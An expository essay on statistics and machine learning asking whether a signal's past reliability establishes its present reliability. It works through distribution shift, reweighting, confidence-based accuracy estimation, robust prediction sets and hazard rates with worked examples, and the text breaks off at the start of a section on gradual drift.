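# Does a signal's past reliability show that it is reliable now?

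## What it means for a signal to be reliable, and to stop being so

A signal is anything observable that is used to judge a hidden state or a later outcome, such as a symptom, a dark cloud, a credit score, or the output of a machine-learning model. The usual reason for trusting a signal is its record, the past cases in which somebody observed both the signal and the outcome. Researchers in several fields ask whether a good record shows that a signal is reliable now. Statisticians ask whether a process is stationary, machine-learning researchers study distribution shift, and biologists study animals that keep responding to something that no longer means what it used to mean.

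The psychologist Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, illustrates the problem with a parent in a jungle who must choose between letting a child swim in the river and letting it climb trees. In the last hundred years, a crocodile has killed one child in the river, and a dozen children have died falling from trees. Yesterday a neighbour reported that a crocodile had eaten her child. A parent who simply adds the new case to the old ones counts two deaths in the river against twelve from trees, and sends the child to the river. A parent may well reject this calculation, and Gigerenzer thinks that is reasonable, because crocodiles may now live in the river, in which case the hundred-year record describes conditions that have ended.

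He compared this with an older thought experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross. A car buyer knows the record of several hundred Volvos and then hears that a neighbour's new Volvo has broken down. The buyer can sensibly count the breakdown as one more case, because nothing suggests that Volvos have changed. The arithmetic is the same at the river, but the parent has grounds to suspect that yesterday's event came from a new process, and counting old cases cannot remove that suspicion.

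In Todd and Goodie's *Testing the Ecological Rationality of Base Rate Neglect*, the base rate, which here is how often crocodiles infest the river, varies from year to year, while a fresh report of an attack remains a good sign that crocodiles are there. The parent's knowledge of the base rate has therefore gone out of date, but what they know about attack reports still holds.

A cue is a signal that nobody produces in order to influence its user, such as day length. A sent signal is one that a sender produces because of its effect on a receiver, such as the neighbour's warning. A signal's reliability is how often it is correct under stated conditions. Certifying that reliability means justifying a stated lower bound on it at a stated time, with a stated confidence and stated assumptions. An example of a certificate is "The test is right in at least 90% of this month's cases, with 95% confidence,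 provided this month's patients resemble last year's", which depends heavily on the proviso about patients. "The test was right in 95% of last year's cases" only describes a record.

### Four measures of reliability

Even when nothing changes, "reliable" can mean several things. Gigerenzer discusses a test for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. Everyone who has the disease tests positive, and so do 5% of healthy people. Among 100,000 people, 100 with the disease and 4,995 without it would test positive. The test detects every case, but only about 2% of the people who test positive have the disease.

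| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 100 (a) | 4,995 (b) | 5,095 |
| Test negative | 0 (c) | 94,905 (d) | 94,905 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Four common measures use these cells. The last column gives their values for the same test in a population where one person in ten is ill.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | 1 in 1,000 ill | 1 in 10 ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
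| Sensitivity | share of the ill who test positive | a / (a + c) | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity | share of the healthy who test negative | d / (b + d) | 95% | 95% |
| Positive predictive value | share of positives who are ill | a / (a + b) | 2% | 69% |
| Accuracy | share of all results that are right | (a + d) / (a + b + c + d) | 95% | 95.5% |

Any of these percentages could be called the test's reliability. A laboratory comparing two tests will want sensitivity and specificity, while a patient with a positive result will want the positive predictive value, which moves from 2% to 69% although the test stays the same. People easily confuse these measures. When researchers gave a version of this problem to sixty students and staff at Harvard Medical School, almost half said that a person with a positive result had a 95% chance of being ill, and only 18% said 2%. Gigerenzer objects that 2% is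 not the only defensible answer, because it assumes that the person is drawn at random from the population in which one in 1,000 is ill, and most patients see a doctor because they have symptoms.

A test can have high accuracy even if it detects nothing. One that declares everybody healthy would be right for 99.9% of the first population. Likewise, in the years when the river has no crocodiles, a parent who glances at the water, sees none and calls it safe will be right every day, however poor the parent's eyesight. The "crocodile present" column is empty, so sensitivity is zero divided by zero, and the record gives no evidence of how well the parent will spot crocodiles once they arrive.

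A reliability figure also applies to a particular set of cases. Gigerenzer gives the example of guessing which of two German cities is larger. If both have more than 100,000 inhabitants and only one has a team in the top football league, that city is larger in over 90% of cases. Finding the figure for villages, or for another country, would require a new count.

Todd and Goodie argue that base rates usually change faster than a signal's sensitivity and specificity. Birth rates differ between countries and years, while pregnancy tests stay equally good at detecting pregnancy. Measles becomes more and less common, but it still comes with red spots. They simulated organisms that each made 10,000 predictions about which of two events would follow a signal. In the 36 simulated environments, the base rate and the signal's accuracy given the event jumped to new random values at different intervals.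 Where the signal's accuracy stayed the same for at least ten times as long as the base rate, a strategy that ignored base rates predicted 72% of events correctly, compared with 74% for a strategy that used both kinds of information. Where base rates were more stable than the signal's accuracy, the strategy that ignored them predicted only 59% correctly. The simulation shows how well the strategies work in each kind of environment, but only the examples support the claim that the first kind is the common one in nature, and Todd and Goodie expect exceptions where signals are social conventions or where sender and receiver have conflicting interests.

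### When the process stays the same, and when it changes

Dividing each cell of the first table by 100,000 gives the joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of each combination of signal x and outcome y. For a person drawn at random from the whole population, the probability of being ill and testing positive is p(positive, ill) = 0.001, and the probability of being healthy and testing positive is p(positive, healthy) = 0.04995. All four measures can be calculated from p(x, y), so they all keep their values if the joint distribution today is the same as the one that produced the record. If it differs, some measures may change while others stay the same, as in the two populations above.

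Such a difference is called distribution shift. If p₀ is the joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y in the record, and p₁ is the joint distribution now, then shift means p₀(x, y) ≠ p₁(x, y). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines the absence of shift as equality of the two distributions. The change may be in the mix of inputs (covariate shift), the frequency of outcomes (label shift) or the probability of an outcome given the input (concept shift).

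Shift can be gradual or sudden. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) lets each case Zₜ = (xₜ, yₜ) come from its own distribution, Pₜ. Under drift, each Pₜ lies within some small distance Δ of the one before it, but the differences accumulate, so the gap after r steps can be as large as rΔ. A signal whose accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point a month loses six points in five years, though no single month looks alarming. In a structural break, Pₜ equals one distribution P up to some moment and a different distribution Q from then on. Under drift, the most recent cases are the best guide, and older ones get gradually worse. After a break, a case from the day before it can mislead as badly as one from ten years before.

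A process is stationary if its statistical properties do not change over time. In symbols, (Z₁, …, Zₖ) has the same joint distribution as (Z₁₊ₕ, …, Zₖ₊ₕ) for every length k and every delay h. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, object to hydrologists using "nonstationarity" as a synonym for change, because even a stationary process describes a system that changes in time. They would reserve the word for changes that are predictable in deterministic terms, which is stricter than the usage in machine learning.

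The average of the past can be a poor estimate for today even when the process is stationary. Suppose that each year crocodiles have a 2% chance of moving into a river that has none, and a 20% chance of leaving once they are there. These rules never change, so the process is stationary, and in the long run the river has crocodiles in one year out of eleven. But a parent who heard about yesterday's attack should not rely on that figure or on the record of the quiet years, because crocodiles that are present this year will probably be present next year too.

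The stronger condition that achieves this is exchangeability. A sequence of cases is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering, so that (Z₁, …, Zₙ) and (Zσ₍₁₎, …, Zσ₍ₙ₎) have the same distribution for every permutation σ. The order of the cases then carries no information. At the river the order does carry information, because an attack yesterday is more informative than one fifty years ago. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that for Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who made the idea central to statistics, exchangeability expressed what a person knows and was not a physical property of the sequence. When someone draws balls from an urn of unknown composition, for example, exchangeability is their judgement that the order of the draws is uninformative.

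De Finetti's theorem explains why so much hangs on it. Score each use of a signal as right or wrong. If the endless sequence of scores is exchangeable, then the probability of any particular run with s right answers among n equals

∫ θˢ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dF(θ)

for some distribution F. In words, the scores behave as though someone had picked one reliability figure θ at the start, from F, and every case had then been right with chance θ, independently of the others. The share of right answers in a long record approaches θ, and because the same θ governs the next case, the record bears directly on it. Without exchangeability there may be no single θ for past and present to share.

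Strictly, exchangeability never holds over time, as Craiu, Gong and Meng (2022) concede in *Six Statistical Senses*. They write that people usually mean something weaker, which is that once known differences are accounted for, the remaining uncertainty about the future is exchangeable with the uncertainty recorded in the past. Anyone who uses a record this way has to say which differences count as known.

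### Sampling error and change error

An old reliability figure can be wrong about the present for two separate reasons. Let r₀ be the true reliability during the period of the record, r₁ the true reliability now, and r̂ the share of right answers in the record. Then

r̂ − r₁ = (r̂ − r₀) + (r₀ − r₁).

The difference r̂ − r₀ is sampling error, which arises because the record contains a limited number of cases and luck affects how many came out right. For n independent cases, its typical size is √(r₀(1 − r₀)/n), which shrinks as n grows. The difference r₀ − r₁ is change error, which comes from changes in the world since the record was made and does not depend on n.

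Suppose a signal used to be right 90% of the time and is now right 80% of the time. If a record of 100 cases from before the drop shows 90% accuracy, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 96%. With 10,000 cases, it runs from 89.4% to 90.6%. Both intervals exclude the current rate of 80%, but the larger record makes the outdated estimate look far more precise.

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, make the same division for statistical estimates in general. They point out that the part due to change can't be quantified without restricting how the distribution may have changed. One possible restriction is a cap δ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. For the average of a normally distributed quantity with variance 1, the 95% interval then extends 1.96/√n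 + √(2δ) to either side of the estimate, where n is the number of cases. With δ = 0.02, that distance is 0.396 for a hundred cases and 0.202 for a million. More data can't bring it below 0.2, and that limit depends on δ, which the analyst has to assume.

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann also describe a way to estimate the amount of change from a single dataset, by measuring how much the results differ between several methods that should give the same answer. This assumes that the change slightly shifts the probabilities of all events at random. That assumption may suit many small disturbances between one survey and the next, but it suits a single large change, such as the arrival of crocodiles, much less well.

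Sampling error is sometimes larger than the error from drift, and *Calibrated inference* (2022) notes that when it is much larger, the error from drift can be ignored. Someone with twenty past cases should worry about the small sample before worrying about drift. The usual remedy for a small sample is to add older cases, but this can make predictions less accurate. Mazzetto and Upfal show that older cases reduce the sampling error but can increase the error from drift, because they come from distributions further from the current one. In Todd and Goodie's simulations, too, strategies with longer memories almost always predicted worse.

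### The inference from past to present

Put in order, the reasoning that leads from a good record to present trust has three steps:

1. The record measured the signal's reliability correctly for the cases it covers.
2. Present cases are relevantly like those past cases.
3. Therefore the old figure holds now.

The measurement in step 1 can fail even when the sample is large. The polls of the magazine *Literary Digest* failed publicly in the 1936 US presidential election. Chasalow and Levy (2021) recount in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that the pollster George Gallup blamed a focus on the number of respondents rather than on how well they represented the electorate. Statisticians have well-understood remedies for such failures, including random sampling and a margin for sampling error. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2.

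The dispute is over step 2, where "relevantly" means alike in whatever determines the measure in question. For sensitivity, the chance of the signal given the outcome must be the same as before, but the base rate may differ. For positive predictive value, the chance of the outcome given the signal must be the same, and a change in the base rate will normally change it. Old cases alone cannot establish either kind of likeness. An analyst who splits the record in two and finds equal reliability in both halves has some evidence of a steady process, but must assume step 2 again to extend that steadiness to the present. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, likewise concludes that a trained model's low error on the training distribution never guarantees low error on every new one, and that inferring one from the other requires some relation between the conditions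 observed and the conditions of use.

Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician David Hand, who wrote that the assumption that a classifier's future cases will match the data it was built from is "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". This is an expert's impression, and Hand gives no rate.

Chasalow and Levy also describe a dispute over this step. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged African Americans the same premiums as white customers for two-thirds of the benefit. The companies cited the 1870 census and other data showing higher mortality among African Americans, and they claimed the difference would be permanent. Activists, who won anti-discrimination laws in several Northern states from 1884, argued partly from equal rights, which did not depend on the mortality figures. They also argued that the Civil War had cut the past off from the present, so deaths under slavery and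 just after it could not represent the lives of free people. They did not mainly dispute the accuracy of the old figures. The insurers assumed continuity, while the activists asserted a structural break. A more careful count of the deaths before 1870 would have reduced the sampling error without settling that disagreement.

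## Which changes leave present reliability recoverable from old data

Old data can still accurately measure a signal's present reliability after a change that left part of the old joint distribution intact, if the analyst knows which part.

For example, a factory might have an alarm that checks each pump every morning. In the past data, the pump was faulty in 20% of checks. The alarm sounded for 90% of the faulty pumps (its sensitivity) and stayed silent for 95% of the healthy ones (its specificity). In 10,000 checks it sounded 2,200 times, 1,800 for faulty pumps and 400 for healthy ones. So 82% of its alarms were correct (its positive predictive value), and it was right in 94% of all checks (its accuracy).

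Better maintenance then cuts the share of faulty pumps to 2%, while the alarm reacts to faulty and healthy pumps exactly as before. In 10,000 checks it now sounds 670 times, but only 180 of those alarms are for faulty pumps. The positive predictive value has fallen to 27%, so a mechanic who answers the alarm finds nothing wrong nearly three times out of four. A manager who tracks only accuracy would miss this, because accuracy has risen slightly, to 94.9%.

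### Three kinds of shift

There are two ways to split a joint distribution into factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y).

Here p(y | x) is the probability of the outcome given the input, and p(x | y) is the probability of the input given the outcome. For the alarm, x is whether it sounds and y is whether the pump has a fault. With p₀ for the record and p₁ for the present, the definitions are:

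- Covariate shift: p₁(x) ≠ p₀(x), but p₁(y | x) = p₀(y | x). The alarm sounds more or less often than before, and each alarm means as much as it used to.
- Label shift: p₁(y) ≠ p₀(y), but p₁(x | y) = p₀(x | y). Faults become rarer or more common, while sensitivity and specificity stay the same.
- Concept shift: p₁(y | x) ≠ p₀(y | x) for some input that still occurs. An alarm, or a silence, no longer means what it did.

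The maintenance example is a case of label shift. It also meets the definition of concept shift, because the chance of a fault given an alarm fell from 82% to 27%. It is easier to handle than most concept shifts because one number, the new share of faulty pumps, determines every change in p(y | x).

### Reweighting the record

Let ℓ(x, y) be 1 when the signal is wrong and 0 when it is right. The present error rate is the average of ℓ over the present distribution:

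E₁ = Σ p₁(x, y) ℓ(x, y).

The analyst has outcomes only from p₀. Multiplying and dividing each term by p₀(x, y) turns the sum into an average over the old distribution:

E₁ = Σ p₀(x, y) · w(x, y) · ℓ(x, y), where w(x, y) = p₁(x, y) / p₀(x, y).

Each old mistake now counts more if cases of its kind have become more common, and less if they have become less common. This reweighting doesn't help while p₁(x, y) is unknown, but assuming a particular kind of shift makes it usable, as Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues show in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Under covariate shift, p(y | x) is the same in the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and leaves w = p₁(x) / p₀(x). Under label shift, p(x | y) cancels and leaves w = p₁(y) / p₀(y).

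In the alarm's record, 2% of all checks were missed faults and 4% were false alarms. After the change in maintenance, faulty pumps get a weight of 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1 and healthy pumps get a weight of 0.98 / 0.80 = 1.225. The present error rate is then 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 1.225 = 0.051, which agrees with the direct count.

This calculation used the new share of faulty pumps, which nobody can observe without inspecting the pumps. Under label shift, however, it can be calculated from the alarm rate. If π is the share of faulty pumps, the alarm sounds for a share 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) of all pumps. Setting this equal to the observed 6.7% gives π = 2%. The method works because the alarm sounds at different rates for faulty and healthy pumps. With more than two possible outcomes, the distributions of inputs for the different outcomes have to be linearly independent, so that none is a mixture of the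 others.

Reweighting also needs overlap, meaning that whatever occurs now must have occurred in the record. Otherwise the formula divides by zero. For covariate shift, this requires p₀(x) > 0 wherever p₁(x) > 0, and for label shift the same condition applies to y. If the inputs include the type of pump and the factory buys a new type, the record has no cases of that type to reweight. Thin overlap is also a problem. If a type made up 1% of 10,000 old checks and makes up half of today's, 100 old cases determine half of the estimate. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, think reweighting is probably impossible when the inputs have many dimensions.

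Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, tested reweighting on classifiers that identify what a user is asking an assistant for. The system acts only on predictions that look trustworthy enough and passes on the rest. The target was a precision of at least 90%, where precision is the share of accepted predictions that are right. The researchers then created label shift by raising the share of requests outside the system's scope to 30%. Precision under the old acceptance rule fell to 75.3%. Resampling the old cases with the true weights and choosing a new rule raised precision to 93.5%, but the system then accepted only 45.5% of requests. With weights estimated from the new inputs, the system accepted 68.7% of requests, but precision was 86.7%, short of the target. So even when the shift is of the assumed kind, errors in the weights can prevent reweighting from fully restoring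 precision.

They also turned some confident correct predictions into errors without changing the distribution of inputs. Weights based on the inputs then all equal 1, so reweighting changes nothing. At a severity of 5%, they could use fresh outcomes to find a rule that accepted 51.7% of requests with 91.3% precision. At 10%, they could not certify a rule in any repetition, even with fresh outcomes.

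Covariate shift is a strong assumption for data about people. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) examined 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same social-science experiments. They used data from one site to predict the result at another, after reweighting for characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. The prediction intervals still missed the other site's result too often. In welfare-to-work experiments that they cite, differences in such characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

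### When the kind of shift is unknown

Suppose the factory has stopped inspecting its pumps. The manager has only the old record and the knowledge that the alarm rate has dropped from 22% to 6.7%. Maintenance may have improved, which would make this label shift. It may instead be covariate shift, if the alarm responds to heat and a cool summer has left fewer pumps running hot, while a hot pump is as likely to have a fault as before.

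| | Record | Now, if covariate shift | Now, if label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm rate | 22% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Pumps with a fault | 20% | 7.9% | 2% |
| Positive predictive value | 82% | 82% | 27% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 98.7% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 96.4% | 94.9% |

Both explanations fit everything the manager knows. Counting alarms for another ten years would measure the 6.7% more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Unless the manager assumes one kind of shift or the other, the positive predictive value could be anything from 0% to 100%.

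New inputs can sometimes rule out label shift. Under label shift, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so the alarm must sound for between 5% and 90% of pumps, and an alarm rate of 3% would rule it out. Covariate shift is compatible with every possible alarm rate.

Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their Proposition 1 assumes that an analyst knows the whole old distribution p₀(x, y) and the whole present distribution of inputs p₁(x), so there is no sampling error. Without assumptions about the classifier, its present accuracy is identifiable if and only if these two distributions and the assumptions about the shift allow only one p₁(y | x).

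Anyone who knows p₁(x) and p₁(y | x) can calculate the accuracy, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose the outcomes are 0 and 1, and two candidates for p₁(y | x), q and q′, both fit what the analyst knows but disagree for some inputs that occur now. Suppose also that a classifier predicts 0 wherever q gives outcome 1 a higher probability than q′ does, and 1 wherever q gives it a lower probability. On every input where the candidates disagree, this classifier is wrong more often under q than under q′, so it has two possible error rates, and the analyst can't tell which is correct.

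The proof constructs a classifier to suit the two candidates, so it doesn't rule out that the accuracy of some particular signals is identifiable. For example, a signal that picks between two outcomes by flipping a fair coin is right half the time under any shift, but this exception doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a useful signal is still useful.

It follows (Corollary 1) that without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves, one for each outcome, whose proportions change. The same new inputs imply one error rate under covariate shift and another under label shift. Their statement that the two rates differ for every classifier is slightly too strong, because the rates are equal if the outcomes were equally common in the record and the classifier's threshold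 is midway between the curves. The corollary needs only one classifier for which the rates differ, such as the pump alarm.

A more cautious kind of prediction, the prediction set, has the same problem. It lists plausible outcomes, and its coverage is how often the list contains the true one. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, require adequate coverage for each class of outcome separately. They describe two possible present situations with the same past data and the same new inputs. In the first, a certain class occurs only among inputs where the model easily recognises it. In the second, it also occurs among inputs where the model rates it as implausible. Without fresh outcomes, a rule has to treat both situations alike, so if it lists the class often enough to be safe in the second, its lists are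 needlessly long in the first. Listing every class every time is always safe but gives the user no information.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence scores

People who run classifiers often have plenty of new inputs and no new outcomes, and they would like an estimate of accuracy all the same. Garg and colleagues proposed a method called Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which uses the confidence score that a classifier attaches to each prediction. It has three steps:

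1. Take past cases with known outcomes that the classifier did not train on, and count its errors. Say it gets 80 out of 1,000 wrong.
2. Find the threshold below which the same number of confidence scores fall. Say 80 of the 1,000 scores are below 0.62.
3. Run the classifier on the new cases and count the scores below that threshold. If 150 out of 1,000 are below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 85%.

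ATC assumes that the number of low scores still matches the number of wrong predictions under the new conditions. The predictions with low scores need not be the wrong ones.

That assumption has to fail for some shifts. If p(y | x) changes but the inputs don't, the confidence scores and the accuracy estimate stay the same, however far accuracy has fallen. ATC can also go wrong when p(y | x) is unchanged. Garg and colleagues analyse an artificial task with one feature that always determines the answer and another that is only correlated with it. ATC's estimate is right when only that correlation changes, but it can be too high when the range of the first feature narrows. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) also warns of substantial bias when a shift alters the relation between confidence and error.

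Other estimators make different assumptions. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes Confidence Optimal Transport, which compares the new confidence scores with the old outcome frequencies. The method assumes that those frequencies have hardly changed, which would be badly wrong in the factory with better maintenance.

In 2022, ATC's estimates of accuracy were typically off by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points on a range of image and text benchmarks, and were two to four times closer to the true accuracy than those of earlier methods. The typical error was larger, about 7 to 18 points, in tests that broke the overlap condition because the new images showed subgroups of a class that were absent from training.

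Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues have since improved on these methods in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026). They tested 197 shifts in three classification tasks, including skin-lesion images from institutions that had not supplied the training data. Giving each predicted class its own threshold reduced ATC's average error from 4.38 points to 3.50, and also rescaling the confidence scores for each class reduced it to 2.93. But when only the two classes rarest in training were present, the existing estimators were off by 27.0 points on average, and the class-specific versions by 21.7.

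These averages describe the shifts the researchers chose to test. Anyone who relies on an estimator's own record is assuming that the next shift will resemble the earlier ones.

### Assuming that the shift is small

An analyst who can't name the kind of shift may still be willing to assume a limit on its size. The simplest measure of size is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

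d = max over events A of |p₁(A) − p₀(A)| = ½ Σ |p₁(x, y) − p₀(x, y)|.

"The signal is right" is one such event. If its probability was r₀ in the record, its present probability r₁ is at least r₀ − d. No better bound is possible without further assumptions, because a shift that turns a share d of all cases from right to wrong lowers the probability by exactly d.

For the alarm, the change in maintenance amounts to a distance of 0.18. An analyst who assumed the distance was no larger than this could conclude that accuracy was at least 76%. If the old figure of 94% came from 10,000 independent checks, allowing for sampling error lowers that minimum to about 75.6%, with 95% confidence. This guarantee depends on the assumed limit, and it is very cautious, since accuracy in fact went up.

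The bound applies to accuracy because accuracy is the probability of a single event. Positive predictive value is a ratio of two probabilities, so it can fall by much more than d. In the factory it fell by 55 points at a distance of 0.18. It could have fallen to zero at that distance, because true alarms made up only 18% of the old checks.

Cauchois and colleagues use the same idea to build prediction sets that stay valid under a range of shifts. The ordinary method, conformal prediction, scores every possible outcome by how badly it fits the input. It then finds a threshold that 95% of the true outcomes in the record scored below, and lists every outcome that scores below it. If old and new cases are exchangeable, the list contains the true outcome at least 95% of the time, apart from a small correction for the size of the record. Robust validation raises the threshold so that the guarantee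 holds for every present distribution within a chosen divergence ρ of the old one.

The calculation is short for the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative changes in probability and halves the result. An event that had probability β in the record now has probability at least

g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)),

or zero if this is negative. With ρ = 0.01, a list that contained the true outcome in 95% of past cases is certain to do so in only about 92% of present ones. To guarantee 95% now, the threshold has to cover about 97.3% of past cases. The formula also applies to accuracy. The change in maintenance has a χ² divergence of about 0.101, and capping ρ at that value puts the floor for the alarm's accuracy at 83%. The total variation bound for the same shift was 76%, so the floor depends on how the analyst chooses to measure size as well as on the limit itself.

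Cauchois and colleagues tried the method on new test images that other researchers had collected by closely following the procedures used to build two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ordinary conformal sets covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of the intended 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. The robust sets covered more of both and were not much larger.

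Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, turn the question around. The analyst first decides how much error is tolerable and then calculates the smallest shift that would exceed it. If R is the cost of a case, such as its prediction error, and y is the highest tolerable average cost, then the stability of the system is

I(y) = min { KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) : the average of R under p₁ is at least y },

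where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The harmful shift that achieves this minimum multiplies the probability of each case by a factor proportional to e^(λR) for some λ ≥ 0, so that costly cases become more common. Namkoong and colleagues argue that people find it easier to choose a tolerable loss than a plausible divergence.

The alarm's old error rate was 6%. If the factory can tolerate an error rate of up to 10%, the stability is about 0.012. A shift with a divergence smaller than this can't push the error rate above 10%, and a larger one does so only if it goes in a harmful direction. The change in maintenance had a divergence of about 0.153, roughly thirteen times the stability, yet accuracy improved.

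When R records only whether the signal was right or wrong, stability depends only on the old error rate, so it can't distinguish two equally accurate signals. Stability is more informative when R is the expected error for people with given characteristics. A model whose errors concentrate in a few groups is then less stable than one with the same average error spread evenly, because modest growth in those groups raises its average error more. Namkoong and colleagues motivate the measure with two models that predicted whether people use healthcare. The models' accuracy was almost identical on data from 2015 but diverged dramatically in the following years.

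The measure covers only shifts towards cases already in the record, because the divergence is infinite if a shift introduces a case to which the record assigns probability zero. It can account for crocodiles becoming more common in a river that has sometimes had them, but not for their arrival in a river with no record of them.

### Where the limit comes from

All these methods need a judgement about how large a shift is plausible. With stability, that judgement comes later, when somebody must decide whether a divergence of 0.012 is likely. New inputs give a lower bound on the shift but no upper bound, because p(y | x) may also have changed. The alarm rate moved by 15.3 percentage points, so the total variation distance between past and present must be at least 0.153.

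Cauchois and colleagues estimate the limit, ρ, from the record itself. Their procedure searches for sizeable subgroups of past cases on which the predictions fit worst, and sets ρ high enough to cover most of them. They reason that future data may well shift as much as the existing data already vary. They call the method heuristic and describe the right level of robustness as an open question. The method is weak when the record was collected under uniform conditions, because it will then produce a small ρ, even though the uniformity may reflect only how the data were gathered.

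In their replicated experiments, Jin and colleagues found that reweighting for people's characteristics did not explain the differences between sites, but the size of the shift in those characteristics helped predict the size of the remaining shift. On a standardised scale, the unobserved shift in outcomes given characteristics was often smaller than the observed shift in the characteristics themselves. Intervals that assumed the unobserved shift was no larger than the observed one contained the other site's result about as often as they should, and were much shorter than worst-case intervals. Jin and colleagues restrict the finding to settings where everyone tries to follow the same procedure and departs from it only for incidental reasons. They would not expect it to hold if one study recruited students and the next only middle-aged people.

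Another approach is to treat the shift itself as random instead of assuming the worst case, as Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann do. *Learning under random distributional shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2023) models change from one period to the next this way, with disturbances that average zero. The probability P of an event given the input then changes by a random amount with variance κP(1 − P), where κ measures the strength of the shift. With κ = 0.01, the 82% chance of a fault given an alarm would typically move by about four percentage points in one period. This approach gives an expected error instead of a guaranteed lower bound, and the user must still supply κ.

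Bansak and colleagues applied the model to the resettlement of asylum seekers in the Netherlands, where long-term outcomes are available only for people who arrived some time ago. They learned from that older group how short-term outcomes lead to long-term ones, then applied the relation to more recent arrivals whose short-term outcomes were already known. This predicted long-term outcomes substantially better than using the older group alone. The model assumes that a change in one period does not help predict the direction of the next change. A steady trend breaks that assumption unless the inputs capture it.

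## How fast an old record loses value

The longer a signal goes unchecked, the more its reliability may have changed. How quickly an old record loses value depends on whether the link between signal and outcome can break suddenly or only drifts, and on how often it breaks or how fast it drifts.

### When the link can break

Suppose a signal was right in 950 of 1,000 trials, and nobody has compared it with outcomes since. Each month there is a 2% chance that its link to the outcome breaks, unnoticed and for good, which leaves the signal right half the time. The link survives t months with probability 0.98ᵗ. The signal's expected reliability, which is the chance that its next indication is correct, is therefore

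0.98ᵗ × 0.95 + (1 − 0.98ᵗ) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.98ᵗ.

After 12 months this is about 85%, and after 24 months about 78%.

A record of 95,000 right answers in 100,000 trials gives the same figures, because the formula doesn't include the number of trials. The possible break adds change error, which more old data can't reduce.

After a year, there is a 78% chance that the signal is still right 95% of the time and a 22% chance that it is right only 50% of the time. The weighted average, about 85%, is the correct figure to use for a single decision. But somebody who relies on the signal a hundred times should expect either about five errors or about fifty, and is very unlikely to see fifteen.

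As a record ages, the bound that can be certified falls sooner than the average does. Certifying any bound above 50% with 95% confidence requires the chance that the link has already broken to be at most 5%. That chance is 4% after two months and 5.9% after three, so from the third month on, nobody can certify more than 50% at that confidence, however good the record was.

All these figures depend on the assumed monthly chance of a break, which statisticians call the hazard rate. The last column of the table assumes that the old rate of 95% is known exactly.

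| Monthly chance of a break | Expected reliability after 12 months | After 24 months | Full months in which a bound above 50% is certifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94.5% | 93.9% | 51 |
| 0.5% | 92.4% | 89.9% | 10 |
| 2% | 85.3% | 77.7% | 2 |
| 5% | 74.3% | 63.1% | 1 |

The signal's own history is a weak guide to the hazard rate. Suppose the 1,000 trials were spread over three years and the link held throughout. If the monthly chance of a break were 8%, 36 months without one would still happen about 5% of the time, so three good years barely rule out a hazard of 8%. At that rate, expected reliability a year later would be 67%. Ruling out a hazard above 2% with the same confidence takes 149 months, more than twelve years. Running more trials each month doesn't help, because the test depends on the number of months. People also stop using signals that have visibly broken, so the ones still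 in use look more durable than such signals generally are.

Records of similar signals give a better estimate of the hazard. If those signals broke 24 times in 1,200 signal-months of use, the estimate is 2% a month, with a 95% interval from about 1.3% to 3%. Expected reliability after a year is then between 81% and 88%. The analyst still has to assume that this signal breaks about as often as the others did.

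The hazard need not be constant. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, define it as a function of how long the present regime has lasted:

H(τ) = P(regime lasts exactly τ steps) / P(regime lasts at least τ steps).

If the hazard H is constant, a link that has held for ten years is as likely to break next month as one that has held for a week. A sensor that wears out has a rising hazard. *BLAST* (2025), which looks for breaks in streams of images, recommends choosing H from knowledge of how changes arise, and using a constant hazard by default when there is no such knowledge. According to *Predictive change point detection for heterogeneous data* (2023), it is hard to get accurate enough predictions from models of this kind when breaks are rare and the hazard is therefore very small, as with some kinds of mechanical wear.

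### Gradual drift and the best window

Now suppose that the link never breaks but the signal's reliability drifts, and that outcomes are available up to the present. The reliability at trial t is θₜ, and it changes by at most Δ from one trial to the next. An analyst estimates today's reliability, θ_T, as the share of right answers in the latest r trials.

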